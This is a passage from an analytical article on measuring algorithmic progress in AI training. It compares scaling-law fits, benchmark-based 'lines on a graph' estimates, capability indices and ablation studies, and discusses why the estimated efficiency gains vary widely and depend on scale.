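In the equation, methods improve at a constant rate. At 7.5 months per halving, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, which multiply to a gain of about 22,000×. Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data. This is partly to be expected, because a direct observation would need an early model trained with a huge amount of compute and a recent one that matched it with very little, and early researchers did not train models with that much compute. One later explanation, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, is that most of the gain appears only at large scale.

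The fast end of the interval, 64× a year, cannot have been the average rate for small models over the whole period from 2014 to 2023. Nine years at that rate would multiply efficiency by 1.8 × 10^16, so a 2023 model could match a 2014 model that took 10^17 FLOP to train with only about six operations, which is absurd. Progress could still have been that fast over a shorter period or at a larger scale. Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of the fast end, but report it for transparency.

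A constant rate averaged over a decade also smooths over large single advances, so it may describe a particular six months badly. The team estimated that the transformer, the model design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), equivalent to about two years of progress at the average rate.

The fit covers only the initial training to predict text, so it leaves out post-training, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach also does not measure progress on tasks such as coding.

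Even for text prediction, perplexity can improve because the training data become more like the test data. In one experiment the paper cites, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by roughly 10%, so this change equals almost four years of progress. They expect the problem to affect only a small number of models. When they restricted the fit to models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text, about 85% of the total, the median was 5.7 months. This makes it less likely that changes in training data explain the whole result.

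### Whitfill's objection

None of the intervals above accounts for possible bias in the fit. The equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, so that in 2023 a small university group would be as efficient as OpenAI. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction.

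Suppose two companies train models in the same year. Company A uses 100 billion tokens, with methods that make each token worth two ordinary ones. Company B uses 200 billion tokens and ordinary methods. Both have 200 billion effective tokens and, if the models are otherwise alike, the same loss. An analyst who assumes their methods are equal will conclude that doubling the data doesn't reduce the loss, and estimate a β close to zero. Since the growth rate is b/β, a β that is too small makes algorithmic progress look too fast.

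Now suppose B has both more data and the better methods. It has four times A's effective data, but the analyst sees only that the amount of data doubled and attributes the whole improvement to that. The estimate of β is then twice the true value, and the estimated rate of progress is too low.

Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better methods can release a leading model with less data, and may not bother to use more. Whitfill ran simulations with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, setting the true growth of data efficiency at 1.57× a year (0.45 in natural logarithms). The fit gave 1.18× a year when dataset size and the hidden quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and 2.5× when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much methods vary between companies, which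 Whitfill had to assume.

To guess the direction of the real bias, Whitfill compares the fitted β with its value in controlled experiments, where researchers vary the amount of data and keep the methods fixed. β is about 0.04 in the fit to published models and about 0.37 in the experiments. The growth rate is b divided by β, so using the experimental value with the same b would make the growth rate about nine times smaller.

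The ninefold correction applies to the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so it makes the halving time nine times longer. Eight months becomes 72 months, and the yearly gain falls from 2.8× to 1.12×. Dividing 2.8× by nine would instead give 0.3×, which would wrongly imply that methods were rapidly getting worse. A developer that accepted the 1.12× figure could nearly ignore algorithmic progress over a six-month interval, since it would add only 6% to effective compute.

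Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass argument, and there are good reasons to doubt that selection explains all of the gap. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that their exponents were low and offered another explanation. About 80% of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, and in that range the steep and shallow scaling laws have similar slopes, so they are hard to tell apart using this data.

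The irreducible loss may also matter. The experimental scaling law includes it, but the preferred equation sets it to zero, and fitting an equation with no floor to a curve that levels off makes the curve look shallower. Ho and colleagues give this explanation little weight because adding an irreducible loss barely changed their exponents. However, their fit put the irreducible loss for WikiText-103 at about zero, so the fit may have missed the floor. The comparisons with Megatron-LM and ALiBi also count against a rate as low as 1.12×, because they do not use β and still gave 1.7× to 2.0× a year.

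But if selection did explain the whole gap, the overstatement would be more than ninefold, because the calculation changes β and leaves b alone. In Whitfill's equations, the kind of selection that makes β too small also makes b too large, since some of the benefit of growing datasets gets counted as progress over time.

### An estimate based on the length of tasks

One way to reduce this problem is to measure the effect of compute within a family of models that share the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker did this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), using a different measure of performance, the "time horizon" developed by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven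 months.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. Its growth then equals the combined growth of training compute and the efficiency multiplier, times a constant that describes how strongly the time horizon responds to compute. Rearranged, with all growth rates in natural logarithms:

growth of multiplier = (growth of time horizon ÷ response) − growth of training compute

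They estimated how the time horizon responds to compute from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families with models of several sizes. The estimated exponent was about 0.454, so ten times as much compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8.

To take an example with round numbers, a doubling every seven months is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62. If training compute grows 4× a year, subtracting ln 4, or 1.39, leaves 1.23, and e^1.23 is about 3.4× a year. With their own data on compute, Whitfill and colleagues get 1.265, or 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Epoch AI's newsletter rounds this to 3× (2× to 40×).

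The response to compute is again the weak point, as the same example shows:

| Response of time horizon to compute | Implied yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7.5× |
| 0.454 | 3.4× |
| 0.55 | 2.2× |

Methods stay nearly the same within a family, so better methods at one company cannot distort the response in the way Whitfill described. But two families are little evidence from which to estimate it. The researchers also inferred the Qwen time horizons from benchmark scores, and METR tested the Llama models less carefully than usual. In both families, the response seems to weaken somewhat in the largest models. If it is weaker still at the frontier, the true efficiency gain is higher than 3.5×.

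Unlike the fit to perplexity, this estimate includes some gains from post-training, so the two measure slightly different things. Both are roughly threefold, which is mildly reassuring, but the intervals are so wide that the estimates could easily agree by chance.

Whitfill and colleagues also give a reason not to assume that either rate will stay the same. In their model, new methods come from experiments, which need compute. If a company's compute grows half as fast, its efficiency multiplier eventually grows half as fast too. This assumes that compute limits progress, rather than the supply of researchers or of AI systems doing research.

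### How Ho sees the result now

Ho has accepted much of the criticism. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) concede in a note that treating all methods from the same year as equally good is dubious. They also call the evidence for a constant rate of progress quite weak. They think researchers have got most of what they can from statistics on published models, and that controlled experiments are now the better way to learn more.

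Ho went further in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, calling the assumption of equal quality "clearly false" and Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill also found a bug in the code behind the 2024 paper, but Ho said it did not change the numbers very much.

Ho still thinks efficiency improves severalfold each year, because estimates made in different ways are all consistent with rapid growth and he doubts this is a coincidence. But he does not think the evidence supports any particular number, including the 3× from his own paper. His best guess is about 10× a year once post-training is included.

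## Estimating the yearly gain from benchmark scores

The scaling-law fit measures progress at predicting text, but a capability buffer has to cover progress at tasks. Benchmark scores are a closer measure of that progress. A simple method is to fix a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how fast the compute fell. For models from 2023 to 2025, this usually gives faster progress than the threefold yearly gain from text prediction, but the results vary widely. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of efficiency progress still disagree by an order of magnitude.

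### Drawing a line through ever cheaper models

Epoch AI's newsletter calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. The analyst chooses a threshold, such as an average benchmark score of 40, and plots the first released model that reached it. The analyst then adds each later model that reached the threshold with less training compute than all the earlier ones, and fits a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of compute against release date. If the line falls by s a year, the yearly gain is a factor of 10^s.

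Two Qwen models that Scher compares illustrate the calculation. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the 6 × N × D shortcut gives 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher adds 10% for post-training, bringing the total to 8.6 × 10^24. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months later and took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times less. The base-10 logarithm of 11 is 1.04, and 7.5 months is 0.625 years, so the logarithm of compute falls by 1.04/0.625, or 1.67, a year. That is a yearly gain of 10^1.67, or 47×. The later model also scored higher, so the compute needed to match the earlier one may have fallen even faster.

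Scher did this systematically for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, with a few corrections. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. Each row below is one line on the graph.

| Score reached | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× |
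| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 to Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 11× |
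| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 to Sep 2025 | 5.7× |

Scher averages the logarithms of the values in the last column, with subjective weights that are zero for the three lines with only two models. The weighted mean is 1.76, or 57× a year, rounded to "60×" in the title. The median is 16×. Averaging the values directly would give about 2,500×, almost all of it from the score of 45.

The median is a better summary than the weighted mean, because leaving out the line for 45 cuts the mean from 57× to 25× but leaves the median at 16×. The three lines that cover more than two years all give between 8.6× and 16×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still repeats the higher figure, giving the range of estimates as 3× to 60× a year.

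Scher forecast a 20× gain for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, and also expressed this as a prediction that others could check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A critic who considered the method unreliable made a similar prediction of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall.

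### One scale for many benchmarks

An average of ten benchmarks is easy to understand, but it gives ten extra points on an easy test the same weight as ten on a hard one. It also favours recent models if the tests are recent. For example, several tests in the Artificial Analysis average involve using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier.

A capability index tries to solve the first problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic curve:

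score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty, and it is steep when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard.

The researchers set WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its expected score is σ(1.60), or 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should get 93%, so WinoGrande hardly separates them. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 6% and GPT-5 61%. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, one version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder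 problems, so its capability lies between the two difficulties.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They fill the gaps by adjusting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. To strengthen those links, they dropped any model with three scores or fewer. WinoGrande has to stay fixed because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions.

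The resulting scores are also uncertain. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has an ECI of 139.6, with an interval from 134.5 to 142.7. Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2 and GPT-5 nano all have central estimates inside that interval, so the index cannot reliably rank the four models.

A single number also hides differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 166 to 164 in September 2026, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a version limited to software engineering. People differ from models even more. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four scales because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A developer worried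 about one dangerous skill has to check that the general index tracks that skill.

### Three estimates from one index

To turn the index into a rate of algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues relate capability to training compute F:

C_m = k × ln F_m + b

k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. As in the time-horizon estimate, k comes from families of models that share the same methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, every other model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that gain through compute alone would take about 6× as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

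The estimate depends almost entirely on k, which enters the calculation twice. With a smaller k, growth in compute explains less of the rise in capability, so more of it is attributed to better methods. More compute is also needed to match the gain from those methods. Two round figures are enough to reproduce the effect. The researchers found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the growth of pre-training compute at 4× to 5× a year. At 4.5×, compute contributes k × ln 4.5 units a year, and better methods contribute the rest.

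| Value of k | Units a year from compute | Units a year from methods | Yearly gain with these round figures | Published gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5× | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| 0.18 (Llama) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 4.7× | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| 0.168 (average) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9× | 6× |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The paper puts the spread across families at 1× to 50×, and Epoch AI's newsletter at 2× to 50×. The index contributes less error. When the researchers randomly dropped some of the benchmarks, the growth of 0.55 units a year varied between 0.43 and 0.64. In the round-figure calculation, that would change the 5.9× to between 2.9× and 10×.

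If a developer quadruples its training compute every year and tests every six months, its effective compute grows 4× between tests by the Llama 2 figure and 8.9× by the Llama 3.1 figure. A sixfold buffer covers the first but not the second. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 differs, and they are suspicious of its result but found no strong reason to leave it out. If the reason is that extra compute adds less capability in larger models, Llama 3.1 would be the better guide to today's frontier.

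Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from families, gives 0.22 and a yearly gain of only 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×). This gain is probably too low, because models with more compute also tend to be newer and have better methods, and the estimate attributes the effect of those methods to compute.

The paper's second approach avoids this by regressing on both release date and compute, which gives a gain of 20× a year (7× to 40×). But compute and release date rise together, so the regression has difficulty separating their effects. Its result again depends mostly on k. A gain of 20× a year, with 0.37 units a year from better methods, implies a k of about 0.12, the same as for Llama 3.1.

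The third approach needs no k, because it uses the fixed-capability line again. The researchers took bands of capability 0.3 units wide and fitted a line to the models in each band that used less and less compute. The median gain was 10× a year, and the results ranged from 2× to 400×. Moving a band by 0.1 units could change the result greatly, from 10× for the band from 1.4 to 1.7 to 300× for the band from 1.3 to 1.6. The bands are also wide enough that two models in the same band may differ meaningfully in capability. With k at 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units is equivalent to a factor of 6 in compute, or a year of progress in the main estimate.

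Ho, Denain and colleagues trust their main estimate more than the lines, which they put in an appendix. Scher finds this preference unconvincing because the main estimate's k comes from only 12 models. That criticism is fair, but although the lines use more models, the estimates from them change a great deal with choices that should hardly matter.

### How the lines go wrong

When a line is fitted to only a few points, its slope depends heavily on each one. Scher tested this by removing one model at a time, then rebuilding and refitting the line. The line for a score of 10 has three models and gives a gain of 70× a year. Depending on which model is removed, that estimate ranges from 1.15× to about ten million×. The line for a score of 20 has eight models spanning more than two years, and its estimate ranges only from 8× to 33×.

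The rule for choosing points adds a bias that more data may not remove. Each model must have used less compute than all earlier ones, so the line can only go down. Suppose three equally capable models, released six months apart, each really took 10^24 FLOP, so there was no progress. If the estimates happen to be 2, 1 and 0.5 × 10^24, all three go on the graph and the line shows a gain of 4× a year. If the same errors come in the opposite order, only the first model goes on the graph, and no line shows efficiency getting worse. Underestimates of compute therefore affect the result more than overestimates. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200× because a couple of models had wrong compute figures.

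The estimate also depends on which models it starts from. A reader of Scher's post objected that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The reader argued that catching up with them would be easy, and would be little evidence of how easy it is to catch up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Scher replied that Llama 3.1 405B affects only the line for 25 and is not the most influential model there. Without Grok 3, the line for 45 still falls by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3,000×. Rerunning the analysis without either model gave a weighted mean of 44× and left the median at 16×. The reader accepted that the two models did not drive the results, but still thought it significant that removing them had changed the weighted mean so much.

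GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier, weaker models lack a score or a compute estimate. The graph therefore uses all of GPT-4's compute as the amount needed to score 5, which makes the early part of that line too steep.

The gap between developers can also exceed a year or two of progress. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, compares DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT. Gopher matched them on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with roughly a tenth of the compute. A reply suggests that Gopher's training data, which included far more books, may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, an analyst whose records began with Pythia could report as new a tenfold gain that DeepMind had made by 2021.

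Differences between companies can produce absurd yearly rates when their models come out close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues warn that a careless analysis would turn this into a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year. The fivefold difference came from the two companies' different choices, not from a month of improvement in training methods. A ratio R over t months becomes R^(12/t) a year, so the same fivefold difference would mean 25× a year between models six months apart, and 2.2× between models two years apart.

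The slow results are suspect for the same reason. The line for a score of 50 has two models, released 36 days apart, and their estimated compute differs by only about 7%. This gives a gain of 2.1× a year, but if the later model used 20% less compute than estimated, the gain would be 20× a year.

Compute estimates are rarely that accurate, and for many models from the leading companies there is no good estimate at all. Scher compared three ways of filtering by Epoch AI's confidence in its figures:

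| Compute estimates included | Weighted mean | Median | Range across lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 47× | 13× | 1.15× to 19,000× |
| Confident or likely (main result) | 57× | 16× | 2.1× to 30,000× |
| All | 55× | 70× | 8.6× to 2.7 × 10^16 |

The weighted mean looks stable partly because it gives no weight to the lines with the most extreme results in the last row. Missing models can also bias a line. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first to reach Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute, but there is no reliable estimate of its compute. Including it would make the line for that level less steep.

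Even a confident estimate of training compute may be too low, because Epoch AI adds up pre-training and post-training but not the compute used to generate training data with other models, as *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating that data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Leaving it out makes phi-4 look about 1.25 times as efficient as it was.

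Finally, developers may tune their models to the benchmarks. If newer models have improved more on the tests than on other tasks, a line fitted to their scores will overstate progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to measure this by fitting the index separately to two groups of recent benchmarks: those on which a major developer had published a score, and those on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the test did not establish that developers were tuning their models to the benchmarks.

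It also did not rule out an effect large enough to matter for a buffer. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute. If tuning had added that much over two years, the true gain behind a measured 6× a year would be 4.2× a year. A published score is also a crude sign of tuning, since developers can train for a test without reporting a score on it.

### Comparing two models at equal compute

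Another way to check these rates is to hold training compute fixed and see how much better a later model scores. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer one does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

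A rough calculation supports the claim of equal compute. Cottier quotes an estimate of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3. OpenAI's model card, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, gives 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips for the larger gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b, which is a little over 210,000 hours. An H100 performs up to about 990 trillion operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that peak. Multiplying the hours for gpt-oss-20b by this achieved rate gives 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

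Epoch AI then converts the difference in MMLU scores into a difference in compute, using the relation between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. This relation indicates how much more compute an older model would have needed to score as well as gpt-oss-20b. Spreading that difference over the years between the two releases gives a gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to between 40× and 4,000× over a little more than five years.

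This comparison is useful because the gap between the two models is long. If the estimate of gpt-oss-20b's compute were wrong by a factor of 2, the yearly gain would change by only about 14%, whereas the same error between models a month apart would change it by a factor of 4,096. But the comparison uses only one pair of models and one benchmark, and a five-year average could hide faster progress in the last year or two. It also attributes the whole improvement to training compute, although gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers and GPT-3 could not. One critic, quoted in a discussion of the gpt-oss models, considers them heavily tuned to the usual reasoning benchmarks and weak at most other things. If so, even 2× to 5× may be somewhat too high.

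## Testing innovations one at a time, and why the gain depends on scale

Published models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them shows roughly how much compute better methods saved but not which methods saved it. To isolate the effect of one innovation, researchers retrain models with and without it. In small experiments, the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 account for a gain of less than 100×, while the scaling-law fit by Ho and colleagues implies about 22,000×. The most likely explanation is that one or two of the innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a developer cannot use a multiplier measured at one scale for training runs at another.

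### Ablations and scaling experiments

In an ablation, researchers remove one innovation from a model, or put an old component back, and retrain it. They then compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. A scaling experiment repeats the comparison at several sizes to see whether the gain changes.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a current example of the calculation. The developers train a baseline model at several sizes and fit a curve to its losses:

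L = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative. If a new method reaches a loss L with compute C, the baseline would have needed compute of ((L − c)/a)^(1/b) to reach the same loss. Dividing that by C gives the efficiency multiplier.

Suppose b is −0.1 and that, at equal compute, the baseline's loss is 2.00 above the floor and the new method's is 1.90 above it. The baseline would need (2.00/1.90)^10, or 1.67, times as much compute to match the new method's loss. If the new method's loss were actually 1.91 above the floor, the multiplier would be 1.58, so even small errors in the loss change the multiplier noticeably.

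When the new method's curve has the same exponent as the baseline's, the multiplier is the same at every scale. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports such a case. The two exponents agreed to three digits, and the new design's multiplier stayed between 1.13 and 1.29 at four scales, with no trend. If the new curve is steeper, the multiplier grows with compute:

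multiplier = k × C^(b_new/b_old − 1)

Here k is a constant. A change in method that behaves like this is a scale-dependent innovation.

### Less than 100× at small scale

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues, who also carried out the study of falling prices, ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They measured these gains for single changes:

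| Change | What it affects | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each attention step instead of after it | Stability of the numbers inside the model | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | How the model represents the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | The mathematical function inside each layer | 1.17× |
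| RMSNorm | A simpler kind of normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying these separately measured gains can overstate the combined gain. A "Retro Transformer" reverts the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. The product of the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The parts of each design suit one another, so putting a single old part into a modern model lowers efficiency partly because that part fits the rest badly. A developer that multiplied its separate gains would, in this case, overstate its effective compute by a factor of 2.7.

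Over a longer period, too, the combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017, whereas the separate gains multiply to 21.7×. The combined figures also depend on how they are estimated. Curves fitted across model sizes give 1.33× for the shorter period and 7.9× for the longer one, while individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×.

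Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so the researchers took estimates from other studies. They put the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, at up to 2×. Better ways of splitting text into tokens might give another 1.68×, and better data up to 3×. Multiplying these three gains by 7.9 gives about 80×, which is probably too high if they also overlap.

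### A gain that grows with compute

To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can draw on all the earlier tokens directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The compute gap between the Retro Transformer and the modern transformer showed no such trend.

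The first version of the paper gave 6.3× and 26× for these two comparisons, and others usually quote those figures. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* places them at 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A power law through the two points has an exponent of ln(26/6.3)/ln(30), or 0.42, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6. The table extends this power law to larger training runs, along with a second one that passes through the upper point and has an exponent 10% lower.

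| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM, exponent 0.42 | Gain with an exponent 10% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.3× | 7.3× |
| 3 × 10^16 | 26× | 26× |
| 10^18 | 110× | 97× |
| 10^20 | 760× | 550× |
| 10^23 | 14,000× | 7,300× |

A transformer's efficiency gain over an LSTM therefore depends on the size of the training run, and could be 6× or 14,000×. The two columns also hardly differ in the range the researchers could test, but at 10^23 FLOP one is nearly double the other.

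The revised paper's estimate is also sensitive to the fitted exponents. These are 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gain grows with an exponent of 0.093/0.067 − 1, or 0.39. The measured gains rose by 25% and 12% in the revision, but the estimated total gain from all innovations by 2023 fell from 6,930× to 3,360×. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485× to 35,860×. A stricter version of the same check gave 17× to 2.16 million×.

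The LSTM's curve in particular is open to doubt. According to Epoch AI, the researchers used less than 10^17 FLOP for every LSTM. At a gain of 26×, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 3 × 10^16, so even the upper point seems to rely partly on extrapolation. The LSTM's performance also depends heavily on its training settings. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. By the fitted exponent, that change was equivalent to using about 8× more compute, as much as the transformer's entire measured advantage at small scale. The researchers acknowledge that searching thoroughly for better LSTM settings at every size might narrow the gap.

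The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Kaplan and colleagues were wrong partly because their models were small. The two recipes perform similarly at that size but diverge at larger sizes, so the correction becomes more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it gave a 3.7× gain at 2023 compute levels, though they don't know which recipe many developers followed.

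The revised total gain is 3,360×, the product of 352× for replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6× for everything else. The first two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the total works out to 2.1× a year. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 still has the earlier figure of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year.

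The researchers compare their total with the 22,000× from Ho and colleagues, but yearly rates are a fairer comparison. An 8-month halving time gives about 93,000× over eleven years, so the experiments account for 2.1× a year out of roughly 2.8×. The yearly rate is also much less sensitive to the extrapolation than the total. The total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, which corresponds to 1.8× to 2.6× a year.

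These figures also don't describe the largest models. The "compute frontier" is a trend through notable models, and the first version put it at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for 2023. GPT-3 had already used about 24 times that much in 2020. If the extrapolation holds that far, the transformer's advantage would be more than three times larger at GPT-3's scale.

### How an old innovation can look like steady invention

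A company might switch from LSTMs to transformers and then change only the size of its training runs, which grow 4× a year. Its efficiency multiplier would rise by 4^0.39, or 1.7×, every year relative to an LSTM, but stay at 1 relative to the transformer it started with. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a similar case, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose multiplier grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM and not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

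Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that most of the 8-month halving time comes from this effect. If transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale, an analyst could report a further tenfold gain over seven years, about 39% a year, even if no algorithm improved during that time.

One commenter doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would make this mistake, because the data include models of many sizes from each period. If later models were no better than earlier ones at equal compute, the fit should have shown no progress. That objection would be right for a fit to transformers alone, but the main fit assumes one pair of exponents for 2012 to 2023, so some of the change in slope could appear as progress over time. Letting the exponents change improved the fit only a little, so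 the data neither strongly support Byrnes's explanation nor rule it out.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much of the measured pace could come from growing compute. In the first version's extrapolation, efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 along the actual trend in compute, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155×, doubling every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× gain came from the switch to transformers, so measuring from just after the switch would show much slower progress.

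### Gains that shrink with scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into two groups. "Compute-independent" innovations bring similar gains at any scale, while "compute-dependent" ones help little or even do harm at small scale but help a lot at large scale. From published results, they estimate gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer and 7× to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, both compute-dependent, and less than 2× for each of the compute-independent innovations. An innovation can also save less compute as models grow.

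They then tested several innovations in small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the same loss.

| Innovation | Their classification | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
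| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
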